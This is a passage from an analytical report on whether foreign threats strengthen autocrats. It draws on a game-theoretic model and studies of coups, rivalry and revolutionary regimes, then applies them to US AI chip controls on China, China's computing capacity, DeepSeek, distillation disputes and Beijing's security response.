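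In an example with invented numbers, security runs from 0 to 100, a hostile ruler does harm equal to 100 minus the security level, and an intervention costs 15. Both *p* and *q* are one half. With no foreign threat, the ruler does best at a security level of 50, which gives a 70% chance of survival.

Suppose a foreign power favours the opposition and could intervene with a three in four chance of producing a friendly government. At a security level of 50, an intervention would prevent an expected 37.5 units of harm at a cost of 15, so the foreign power would go ahead. To deter it, the ruler has to raise security to 80, where an intervention would prevent only 15 units and is no longer worthwhile. The extra police also make it harder for the opposition to seize power, so the ruler's chance of survival rises to 85%.

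If the foreign power also dislikes the opposition, removing the ruler produces a friendly government only one time in four, and a security level of 40 is enough to prevent an intervention. But the opposition would be in more danger than the ruler if it took power, because removing it would let somebody else take over, with an even chance of being friendly. The foreign power would intervene because doing so would prevent an expected 30 units of harm. The opposition can foresee this, so it never challenges the ruler.

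| | No foreign threat | Foreign power favours the opposition | Foreign power dislikes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Ruler's chance of survival | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Value of office if the ruler survives | 75 | 60 | 80 |
| Expected value to the ruler | 52.5 | 51 | 80 |

The bottom row shows why the ruler did not choose a security level of 80 to begin with. The foreign power that favours the opposition makes the ruler safer but slightly worse off, because the extra security uses up some of the spoils. A foreign power that dislikes both sides makes the ruler safer and richer.

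In the model, rulers also have a reason to repress moderate opponents more than extremists. Di Lonardo and colleagues show in an extension that a foreign power becomes less willing to intervene when repression makes a friendly opposition less likely to take over afterwards. Weakening a hostile opposition makes the foreign power more willing to intervene, because it no longer fears that someone worse will take over. Bocconi University suggests that this could explain why Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, concentrated his attacks on groups friendly to the West rather than on Islamic State or the al-Qaeda affiliate Al-Nusra.

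A hostile opposition may be able to convince a foreign power that it has changed, and then the threat of intervention against a new government no longer protects the ruler. In Syria, a group that had grown out of Al-Nusra overthrew Assad in December 2024. The United States did not remove the new government, and within a year had lifted most of its sanctions on Syria.

Another extension covers propaganda. If the opposition doesn't know how the foreign power regards it, the ruler benefits from making it expect hostility. The opposition is then less willing to challenge the ruler, who needs fewer police. A Chinese general who believes that Washington wants to keep China weak, whoever governs it, would expect little American help after a coup.

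The model's main conclusion, that a foreign threat can only make an autocrat safer, depends on the generous assumption that the ruler knows how much security would make intervention pointless and can always afford it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though Saddam Hussein ran one of the most repressive states in the world. The ruler also loses some protection against a hostile opposition when Di Lonardo and colleagues allow interventions to fail in the model, because the opposition will sometimes risk the foreign power's attack in the hope of surviving it.

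### Coups, unrest and repression

The statistical evidence that foreign threats protect rulers is clearest for coups. Talmadge and Piplani (2016) argue in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* that a long conflict with another state removes many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. For instance, a tank brigade on a distant border cannot easily seize the presidential palace. Talmadge and Piplani tested this with event history modelling, which estimates what raises or lowers the risk of an event over time, and found that the risk of a coup fell during long conflicts.

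Foreign threats may make coups much less likely. Arbatli and Arbatli (2016), in *External Threats and Political Survival*, studied disputes between 1960 and 2000 in which states threatened, displayed or used force. Involvement in these disputes was associated with about 60% fewer coup attempts. However, rulers who feel safe at home may be more willing to confront other states, which could explain some of the association.

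Two great powers can be rivals for decades without fighting. The closest evidence on that situation comes from *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry* (Bak, Chávez and Rider, 2020), which compared countries with and without strategic rivals, meaning states that pose a persistent threat even when there is no military conflict. Countries with rivals had more unrest and more challenges to the regime, although such threats are usually thought to unite a country. Bak and colleagues argue that a regime's supporters and opponents respond differently to the threat. Governments with rivals also relied more on repression, which Bak and colleagues attribute to scarce resources and political intolerance. The effects varied with the political system and with how threatening the rival seemed.

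These results are compatible with the findings on coups. A general may gain money and status from a foreign threat, while a factory worker faces higher taxes or conscription. A foreign threat might therefore reduce the risk of a coup but increase the risk of a popular uprising.

The two effects could nearly cancel out. Coups account for 35% of past regime endings and popular uprisings for 17%. If rivalry reduced successful coups by 60% and doubled successful uprisings, 96 regimes would still fall for every 100 that would have fallen without rivals. The doubling is invented, since Bak and colleagues measured unrest and not the fall of regimes. Still, even a large reduction in coups need not make regimes last much longer, and a regime with little risk of a coup would gain even less from the reduction.

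Repression may keep the extra unrest from escalating. *International Conflict Involvement, Domestic Repression, and the Escalation of Civil Conflict* (2023) used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another works through a third. It found that civil conflict was less likely to escalate when governments increased repression during an international conflict, and more likely to escalate when they kept repression steady or reduced it. This fits the model, in which a threatened ruler adds security and becomes safer as a result. But governments that can increase repression during an international conflict are probably already stronger, which may explain some of the difference.

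A foreign rival may make it easier for military regimes to give up power. *International conflict, military rule, and violent authoritarian breakdown* (2019) examined how authoritarian regimes ended after the Second World War. Of 199 breakdowns, 112 caused no deaths and 26 caused more than a thousand. In any given year, a military regime had a 5.8% chance of breaking down with at least one death if it had no enduring rival, and a 0.6% chance if it had one. The gap was even wider for deadlier breakdowns, but these are so rare that the result was not statistically significant.

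According to the study, generals who face a foreign enemy are more willing to leave peacefully because they know the next government will still need them. South Korea's military-backed government accepted free elections in 1987 with a hostile North Korea next door. The American ambassador at the time thought that fear of the North had made the generals more reluctant to use force against protesters. Foreign conflict did not have this effect on other kinds of authoritarian regime, so the finding is of little use for predicting the behavior of a ruling party like China's, whose leaders have no military role to return to.

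### Regimes that survived early wars

Some of the longest-lasting dictatorships of the past century began under extreme foreign pressure. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way 2022) lists 355 autocracies since 1900 and classes 20 of them as revolutionary, meaning that a mass movement violently overthrew the old state and then tried to transform society. About 71% of the revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the others, and they were roughly a fifth as likely to break down in any given year. The gap was smaller among party-based regimes alone. Revolutionary origins still predicted longer survival after controlling for income, growth, oil wealth and regime type.

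In the proposed explanation, new revolutionary governments recklessly seize property, attack religious institutions or try to export their revolution, which provokes enemies at home and abroad. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. The regimes that survived came out with a united elite, a loyal army and few remaining rivals. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), using data on authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015.

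Cuba's revolutionary army had about 5,000 soldiers when Fidel Castro took power, and the threat of an American-backed invasion led him to expand it to 300,000. In Russia, fear of Western powers helped to dissuade Leon Trotsky from challenging Stalin when he might have succeeded. Military defeats had helped to bring down the tsar in 1917, but Stalin's regime survived much worse defeats in 1941. According to one account, when Stalin's colleagues came to see him that summer, he apparently expected them to arrest him, but they asked him to lead the war effort.

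The regimes that avoided war also support the argument. Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau scaled back their radical programmes to avoid a confrontation, and Levitsky and Way describe all three as less stable. Of the 20 regimes, only those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau fell to their own armed forces.

However, the revolutions that produced these durable regimes had already broken the old army and put committed believers in charge, which would have made the regimes harder to remove even in peacetime. Many of the wars were also partly or wholly civil wars, so the cases cannot isolate the effect of a foreign enemy.

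The theory also concerns a regime's early years. China's Communists did most of their formative fighting before they took power in 1949, and almost none of those fighters are still alive. A rivalry that intensified seventy years later might also unite today's officials, but evidence from young regimes cannot show this. The Soviet elite split even though the regime had gone through a violent revolution and a civil war and faced a hostile rival to the end.

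### Defeat, sanctions and the cost of keeping up

Four of the 20 revolutionary regimes fell early because they lost a war: Finland's in 1918, Hungary's in 1919, Cambodia's in 1979 and Afghanistan's in 2001. All four ruled small states highly exposed to foreign intervention. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge provoked its much stronger neighbour Vietnam, and the Taliban refused to break with al-Qaeda after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

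Defeat can also bring down a regime when the victor doesn't occupy the country, as it did in Argentina. Greece's military rulers backed a coup in Cyprus in July 1974, Turkey invaded the island, and within days the generals handed power to civilians. But a ruler can survive a defeat if he has enough loyal troops left to put down the opponents it encourages. After Saddam Hussein lost Kuwait in 1991, uprisings broke out across much of Iraq, but his troops crushed them and he remained in power for another 12 years.

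In *Dealing with Tyranny*, Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010) studied sanctions between 1960 and 1997 and found that personal dictators were more vulnerable to them than other autocrats. Personal dictators often pay their supporters with money from abroad, whereas ruling parties and military governments can more easily raise taxes or shift spending. China has a ruling party and a large tax base, which should make it fairly resistant to sanctions, although Xi Jinping's concentration of power may have made it a less typical party regime.

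The burden of an arms race depends on the relative size of the two economies. If a country spends 3% of its income on its armed forces, a rival with half the income has to spend 6% to match it. That money cannot go to consumers or to the supporters on whom a ruler depends. The Soviet economy was much smaller than America's. China's is roughly two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and larger than America's after adjusting for China's lower prices. An arms race would therefore strain China less than it strained the Soviet Union.

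### When the balance between great powers shifts

Small countries' politics often depend on which great powers are strong. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) studied sovereign states from the early nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth. It found that rising income makes countries more likely to become and remain democratic, but that the effect was particularly weak after the Second World War. Between 1850 and 1940, about half of the countries with an income above $3,500 per person (in 1996 dollars) were democracies. After 1945, democracies were a majority only among countries with an income above $5,500.

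The Cold War seems to have kept many countries under authoritarian rule. Of the 70 countries that were not democratic in 1960, 54 were still authoritarian in 1990. Five of the 16 that changed did so directly after the Soviet collapse. By the end of the century, almost two thirds of all countries were democracies.

Boix argues that great powers change the balance inside smaller countries by supporting friendly factions. The proportion of democracies was lowest when authoritarian great powers dominated, as the Holy Alliance of Russia, Austria and Prussia did after 1815, and highest after the Cold War, when the dominant power was a democracy. According to *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2016), the dictatorships that Washington and Moscow had supported lost this help when the Cold War rivalry faded, which indirectly led some of them to fall.

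The model of foreign threats can explain why rulers who depend on a foreign patron are fragile. Di Lonardo and colleagues also consider a ruler whom the foreign power likes but whose opponents it dislikes. That ruler needs no domestic security, because the foreign power would remove anyone who took over, but becomes vulnerable on losing the patron's support. Afghanistan's Communist president, Najibullah, stayed in power for three years after Soviet troops withdrew in 1989, but he fell within four months after Moscow's aid ended in January 1992.

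An autocrat can also get help from other autocracies. Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz studied 250 autocratic regimes between 1949 and 2008 and found that regimes with closer ties to other autocracies were less likely to break down. Countries such as Russia and Iran can give their partners diplomatic and material support and shield them from pressure to democratise. An authoritarian AI power could offer such help to many governments at once.

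Seva Gunitsky's book *Aftershocks* (2017) attributes waves of regime change to "hegemonic shocks", in which great powers suddenly rise or fall. According to the University of Toronto's description, these shocks are rare and brief but create unusual opportunities for change. Kyle Lascurettes, reviewing the book for H-Diplo/ISSF, says rapid shifts in power between leading states can account for a surprising amount of what happens to regimes within countries. Boix's dates fit this well. Democracy spread quickly in the early 1920s, the late 1940s and the 1990s, after one great power was defeated or another collapsed. Many of the reversals came in the 1930s, as Germany rearmed under Hitler, and in the 1950s, early in the Cold War.

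Shocks can also favour autocracy. Gunitsky applies the theory to the spread of fascism and communism, so an authoritarian state that pulled far ahead in AI might set off a new wave of autocracy. If neither AI power pulled ahead, many smaller dictatorships might survive, as they did between 1960 and 1990.

These findings explain what happened to smaller countries much better than what happened to the great powers. The Soviet collapse was the shock that helped spread democracy elsewhere, and a theory about the effects of such a shock does not explain why it happened.

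### When a threat helps a ruler

A foreign threat helps an autocrat most when it is frightening enough to keep officers loyal but not strong enough to defeat the regime. Much also depends on whether the ruler can afford to defend against it. Seizing the Falklands helped Argentina's generals while they seemed to be winning. Cuba's government could build an army large enough to deter an American invasion, partly because the Soviet Union helped pay for it, but Cambodia's government could not stop a Vietnamese invasion.

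The opposition's relationship with the foreign power also affects whom the ruler represses and whether anyone dares to challenge the ruler. Citizens may envy a rival country as well as fear it, as many in the Soviet bloc did. The statistical studies measure conflict and rivalry much better than envy, so they may miss one of the main ways a democratic power can threaten a dictatorship.

### A ruler with nuclear weapons

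Most of the evidence comes from countries much weaker than China, so it may be a poor guide to China. *A Tale of Two Dilemmas* (2020), a doctoral dissertation, argues that militarily weak states get caught in a vicious cycle of coups and conflict. A strong state may escape that cycle. Of the 20 revolutionary regimes, only the Soviet Union's and China's came to rule nuclear-armed great powers. The Soviet regime has fallen, and China's is still in power.

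Nuclear weapons make an invasion so dangerous that the threat of one loses much of its effect on domestic politics. In the numerical example, an intervention that cost more than 75 would never be worthwhile, even if the ruler had no domestic security. A foreign power that favoured the opposition could then neither remove the ruler nor frighten the ruler into hiring more police. The ruler would return to a security level of 50 and a 70% chance of survival, as if the foreign power did not exist. A ruler whose opponents were also hostile to the foreign power would lose the protection that the threat of invasion had provided.

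Foreign threats may also reduce the risk of coups less in a country like China. A rivalry across the Pacific does not keep most of the Chinese army at a distant front, although a war over Taiwan would occupy much of it. The Party has never lost power to a coup, so there is less risk to reduce.

The findings on rivalry probably apply better, since Bak and colleagues studied threats that persist without fighting. Nuclear weapons also do not protect a ruler from foreign threats that need no army. Bunce and Koesel, in *International Threats and Authoritarian Resilience*, focus on two of these, efforts to promote democracy and the spread of political change from one country to another. A government that feared them would have good reason to buy more surveillance and censorship, which AI makes cheaper.

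A foreign power could also help the opposition directly, with logistical or other support that makes it easier to challenge the ruler. In another extension of their model, Di Lonardo and colleagues find that such support reduces the ruler's chance of survival at any given level of security. But in the model, the foreign power supports only a friendly opposition, and only when the ruler already has more security than is needed to prevent an invasion. A nuclear-armed autocracy meets the second condition, because it can prevent an invasion with hardly any police.

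The ruler may respond to foreign support for the opposition by increasing security further. In the model, the foreign power wants that response, because a ruler who spends more on control at home does less harm abroad. The support can therefore serve the foreign power's interests even if the ruler stays in office and the country becomes more repressive.

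## American chip controls and Beijing's response

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's access to the chips used to train and run advanced AI. Nuclear weapons do little to deter this kind of pressure, and it has lasted long enough to show how Beijing reacts. The controls might weaken the Communist Party's hold on China by depriving it of computing power. They might also give the Party a reason to tighten control and Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

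### Four years of controls and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which technologies need an export licence. Its rules mostly affect Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips.

| Date | Washington's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and equipment for making advanced chips | Nvidia sells China modified versions, the A800 and H800 |
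| October 2023 | Restricts the modified chips too | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, runs short of it |
| January 2025 | Announces a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule | The new Trump administration drops it in May |
| Spring 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Washington allows sales that summer, but Beijing discourages them |
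| January 2026 | Agrees to consider sales of the stronger H200 | Beijing restricts imports |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for data centres that rent many chips to Chinese companies | Existing providers have until February 2027 to get one |

Nvidia easily designed around the first rules. It cut the speed at which A800 chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and it slowed the H800 in the same way. DeepSeek then used the H800 for its language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security also took a long time to prepare new rules, which may have let Chinese companies stockpile chips and equipment.

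Some of the later reversals came out of trade bargaining. In 2025 Washington restricted chip-design software, then lifted the restriction when China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. It also let Nvidia sell China the H20 in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200, again for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). BIS put this into effect the following month by reviewing license applications case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

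Beijing then kept most of the chips out. In July a senior American official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Beijing let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval, and Nvidia had stopped shipping more (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

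Meanwhile, other chips were arriving illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of this, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

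Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said its November rule would stop them from using remote access to get round shipment limits. The rule applies to any data centre worldwide that provides a company headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power, wherever that company's staff work. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) converts to only about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

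### How much computing power China has

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the clearest picture of a single Chinese site. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia and used the type, size and number of its cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could handle. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming a four-month gap between sale and installation. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about three quarters of the work of an H100, so by this estimate the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s.

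Horinger has an estimated capacity of about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

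A country can spread its chips over many sites, so the size of its largest site is an imperfect guide to how many chips it has. The figures below are rough and come from several sources.

| Computing power | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 |
| All Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies used remotely in 2026 | 1 million |
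| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 700,000 or more |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 |

The remote figure comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that predates the November rule and forecast a rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The smuggling figure is based on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips reached China. Converting that power at Horinger's efficiency gives about 700,000, which is probably an underestimate because Nvidia's chips are more efficient than Huawei's.

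If these estimates are even roughly right, Chinese companies have been getting more computing power from smuggled or rented American chips than from Huawei's best chip. The controls failed to block a large amount of computing power, but they also made China depend on smugglers and on foreign companies that rent out chips, and Washington can put pressure on both. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the November rule.

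The chips in Hong Kong would have added the equivalent of more than seven Horingers. Beijing evidently preferred to go without them for a while rather than let its companies depend on Nvidia again.

Huawei can't fill the gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and that export controls will probably keep it from catching up by 2030. Memory is currently the tightest limit. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times.

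The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington came closer than Beijing to allowing sales on that scale.

### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

A chip shortage matters less if companies can get more out of the chips they have. At the start of December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The chips were already handling a large volume of user requests.

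By DeepSeek's figures, the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens (fragments of words) a second, with an average input of 98,400 tokens. Much of that speed came from reusing earlier work. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's official Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that 97.2% of the input was already in the system's cache, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. DeepSeek did not release all of the caching and scheduling software, so another company may not get the same results.

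State media presented the release as proof that Chinese chips were now good enough. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, describes investors rushing to buy shares linked to Huawei. But the evidence concerns only running a finished model, which is easier to adapt to a particular chip than training a new one. An expert quoted in the Science and Technology Daily article made the more modest argument that moving everyday use to Chinese chips would free the best foreign chips for training.

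### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can also benefit from American computing power without having the chips, through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and trains another model to imitate them, all without needing the stronger model's parameters. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

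On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in November, reports that in July Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

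Both sides have an interest in their own version, and events may not settle which is right. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026), Parekh describes how Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggling, remote access and distillation at the same time in November, and says the American lead is stretching to nine months, from between three and six. If Chinese progress slows, it will be hard to tell which of the three restrictions caused it.

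Distilling an American model can also carry its political answers into a Chinese model, and the developer then has to train them out. A developer that loses access to American models will rely more on Chinese text, much of which censors have already shaped. Restricting access could therefore make Chinese models slightly weaker and slightly easier to keep in line with the Party.

### Self-reliance and the "AI Plus" plan

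China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. In 2014 the government adopted a policy to make that industry a world leader by 2030. American sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion that year to $6.8 billion in 2021, so Chinese factories were expanding rapidly while Washington still allowed most of the trade. According to the Congressional Research Service, Beijing tends to restrict foreign companies' access to its market once Chinese companies can compete.

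The controls gave this policy the customers it had lacked. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to spend months adapting their software to Huawei's. After the controls, they had to consider doing so, and DeepSeek's release shows how far one of them has gone.

Beijing remained wary of Nvidia's chips even after Washington eased its controls. China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20 and, in September 2025, effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip. Beijing then held up the H200. This suggests that the government wanted self-reliance for its own sake, since it should have welcomed the H20 and H200 if American restrictions were its only motive. But it could also have concluded from three years of changing rules that Washington might cut off the supply of any American chip, in which case easing the controls came too late to undo their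 effect.

In August 2025, China's State Council set out the "AI Plus" initiative, a plan to spread AI through almost every part of national life. Its six areas are science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The governance part covers public safety, law enforcement and control of the internet, according to a summary in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. The government wants AI devices and agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

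Rivalry explains little of this plan's basic aim. China had an "Internet Plus" plan in 2015 and a national AI plan in 2017 that aimed for world leadership by 2030. The 2017 plan also called AI irreplaceable for maintaining social stability because it could detect changes in what groups of people were thinking. The police platform in Xinjiang was already flagging people by then. Beijing's interest in AI as a tool of control therefore predates the chip controls by at least five years.

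### Companies, travel and security law

The Party's influence over technology companies also has older roots. It had long required Party cells in private companies, and in 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a board seat. The crackdown on Alibaba and Didi had domestic causes. The rivalry has led officials to interfere more directly in business decisions, and they now decide how many American chips ByteDance or Tencent may import.

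Travel limits on AI researchers have the clearest connection to the rivalry. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might have them detained as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a precedent, since Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

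Even in restricting AI researchers' travel, Beijing was extending an existing practice. Local authorities had been collecting officials' passports for years, and more recently those of many schoolteachers. But AI researchers at private companies had been among the freest people in China to travel, and they are becoming more important to the state. Keeping them at home reduces the chance that they will leave for good or pass on secrets. It also makes them less likely to see how people live elsewhere, which Caplan thought had demoralised the Soviet elite.

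Before the first American chip controls in October 2022, China had already passed most of its main security laws, including a National Security Law in 2015, an intelligence law in 2017 and a Data Security Law in 2021. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law widened the definition of spying. It came only nine months after the controls, but it continued a trend under way for most of Xi Jinping's time in power.

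### Chen Yixin's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the fullest official statement of these fears in the internet regulator's journal in September 2026. His ministry runs both foreign intelligence and the secret police. Chen lists six kinds of risk and puts political risk first, writing that AI is "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he blames "hostile forces" for using the technology to cheaply fabricate rumours and stir up anger.

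On cybersecurity, he cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software weaknesses and write programs that exploit them. He does not claim that anyone has used them against China. The other risks he lists are espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and changes in warfare.

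Some of these fears would exist without an American rival. A Chinese dissident can write rumours with a Chinese open-weight model, and the Party was censoring political rumours long before chatbots existed. The cyber threat is real and depends much more on the rivalry. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had given a similar warning about frontier models in June, although Martin notes that attacks have not risen in proportion to the number of weaknesses found. The same models can also help Chinese hackers. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product.

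Chen's proposals combine defence with domestic control. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, faster legislation, and more research on chips and software. Chen also complains that Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products. This is a real security problem and also a convenient argument for keeping people away from chatbots that do not follow the Party's line. A security minister gains money and authority when leaders take such threats seriously, so his article is better evidence of how the ministry uses the rivalry than of how dangerous American AI is to the Party.

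The next day, the regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework. It focuses on autonomous agents and robots, and lists "loss of control" as a core risk, which also worries many Western researchers. The framework is guidance, not law. Chen's article almost certainly did not cause the release, because the regulator had issued earlier versions in September 2024 and September 2025. The release was timed to an annual cybersecurity week, and its subject reflects what AI agents had become able to do.

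### Public opinion under American pressure

A foreign threat may rally people behind their government, but experiments give only limited support for this in China. In research published in 2019, the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones showed Chinese citizens foreign criticism of their country's record on women's rights. Criticism from the United States could make them more satisfied with conditions at home, apparently because they took it as an attack on China by a hostile power.

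Unlike criticism, economic restrictions can make people poorer. The closest experiments on restrictions come from Russia. In a study also published in 2019, Timothy Frye told some survey respondents there about Western sanctions. This did not raise support for the Russian government, and some groups became less supportive, but it did make people think worse of the countries imposing the sanctions.

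Chinese surveys from the trade war are harder to interpret. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that average trust in the central government rose from 8.2 to 8.9 out of ten between June 2019 and May 2020, while favourable feeling towards the United States fell from 5.8 to 4.8. Washington was restricting Huawei during those months, but China was also bringing its first covid-19 outbreak under control while hospitals in New York filled up, so the restrictions may not explain the changes.

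People may also hide what they think. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Party when asked directly. In list experiments, where respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones, support was between 50% and 70%. Tension with a foreign enemy could make people more afraid to criticise the government, and direct surveys would then show higher support even if loyalty had not grown.

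American pressure therefore seems more likely to turn Chinese people against the United States than to make them fonder of the Party. Chip controls may affect both attitudes less than tariffs do, because a shortage of H100s does not raise food prices. The shortage most affects engineers and executives at AI companies, and surveys of the general public include very few of them.

### Whether fewer chips mean less control

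Chip controls can weaken surveillance only if surveillance needs a lot of chips. If 1.4 billion people each sent 100 messages a day of 30 tokens each, reading them all with a fairly small language model (ten billion parameters) would take about 2,400 H100s at ordinary efficiency, or 3% of Horinger. No plausible export control could keep China below that level. Face recognition also runs on modest hardware, and police forces had bought a great deal of it before October 2022.

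If the same model also processed video from 500 million cameras, at one frame a second and 250 tokens a frame, it would need about six million H100s, or more than five times the computing power of Colossus 2. The police could greatly reduce that number by using simpler software to select scenes for the model, but they would then miss some of what a better system could detect. A shortage of chips could also delay the more advanced AI that a ruler would need to replace soldiers or officials. Renting chips in Malaysia would not help much with either task, since a security service is unlikely to send its secrets to a foreign data centre.

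The controls do little to limit the surveillance China already has, but they might slow some of what it could build next. The case that they strengthen the regime is also mixed. Beijing had chosen self-reliance, AI policing and strict security laws before the controls began, but the rivalry has since led it to tighten control over AI researchers and what their companies buy. The rivalry has also steered business towards Huawei, which sells surveillance systems to the police and chips to DeepSeek.

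## Three strategies for a democratic power and their effects on its rival's regime

People who support chip controls disagree about what the controls should achieve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to gain a commanding lead in AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors think a bid for dominance is so dangerous that each power should be ready to sabotage the other's. Others want Washington and Beijing to agree on limits. Only Amodei says much about how China is governed, but all three strategies would affect the Communist Party's hold on power.

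### A lead for the democracies

Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear but perhaps temporary advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and delaying its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

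Under this bargain, a dictatorship would have to stop competing but would not have to hold elections. Amodei expected political change to come from information. Democracies with better AI might offer news and AI services that autocracies could not block, including advice for dissidents on how to organise. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the idea, outlines a scenario in which Beijing would get AI-enhanced goods and services only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan and other neighbours. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens who had learned about democracy would build a movement for reform. The commentary acknowledges that this may sound unlikely and says it is possible only if democracies monopolise the most powerful AI.

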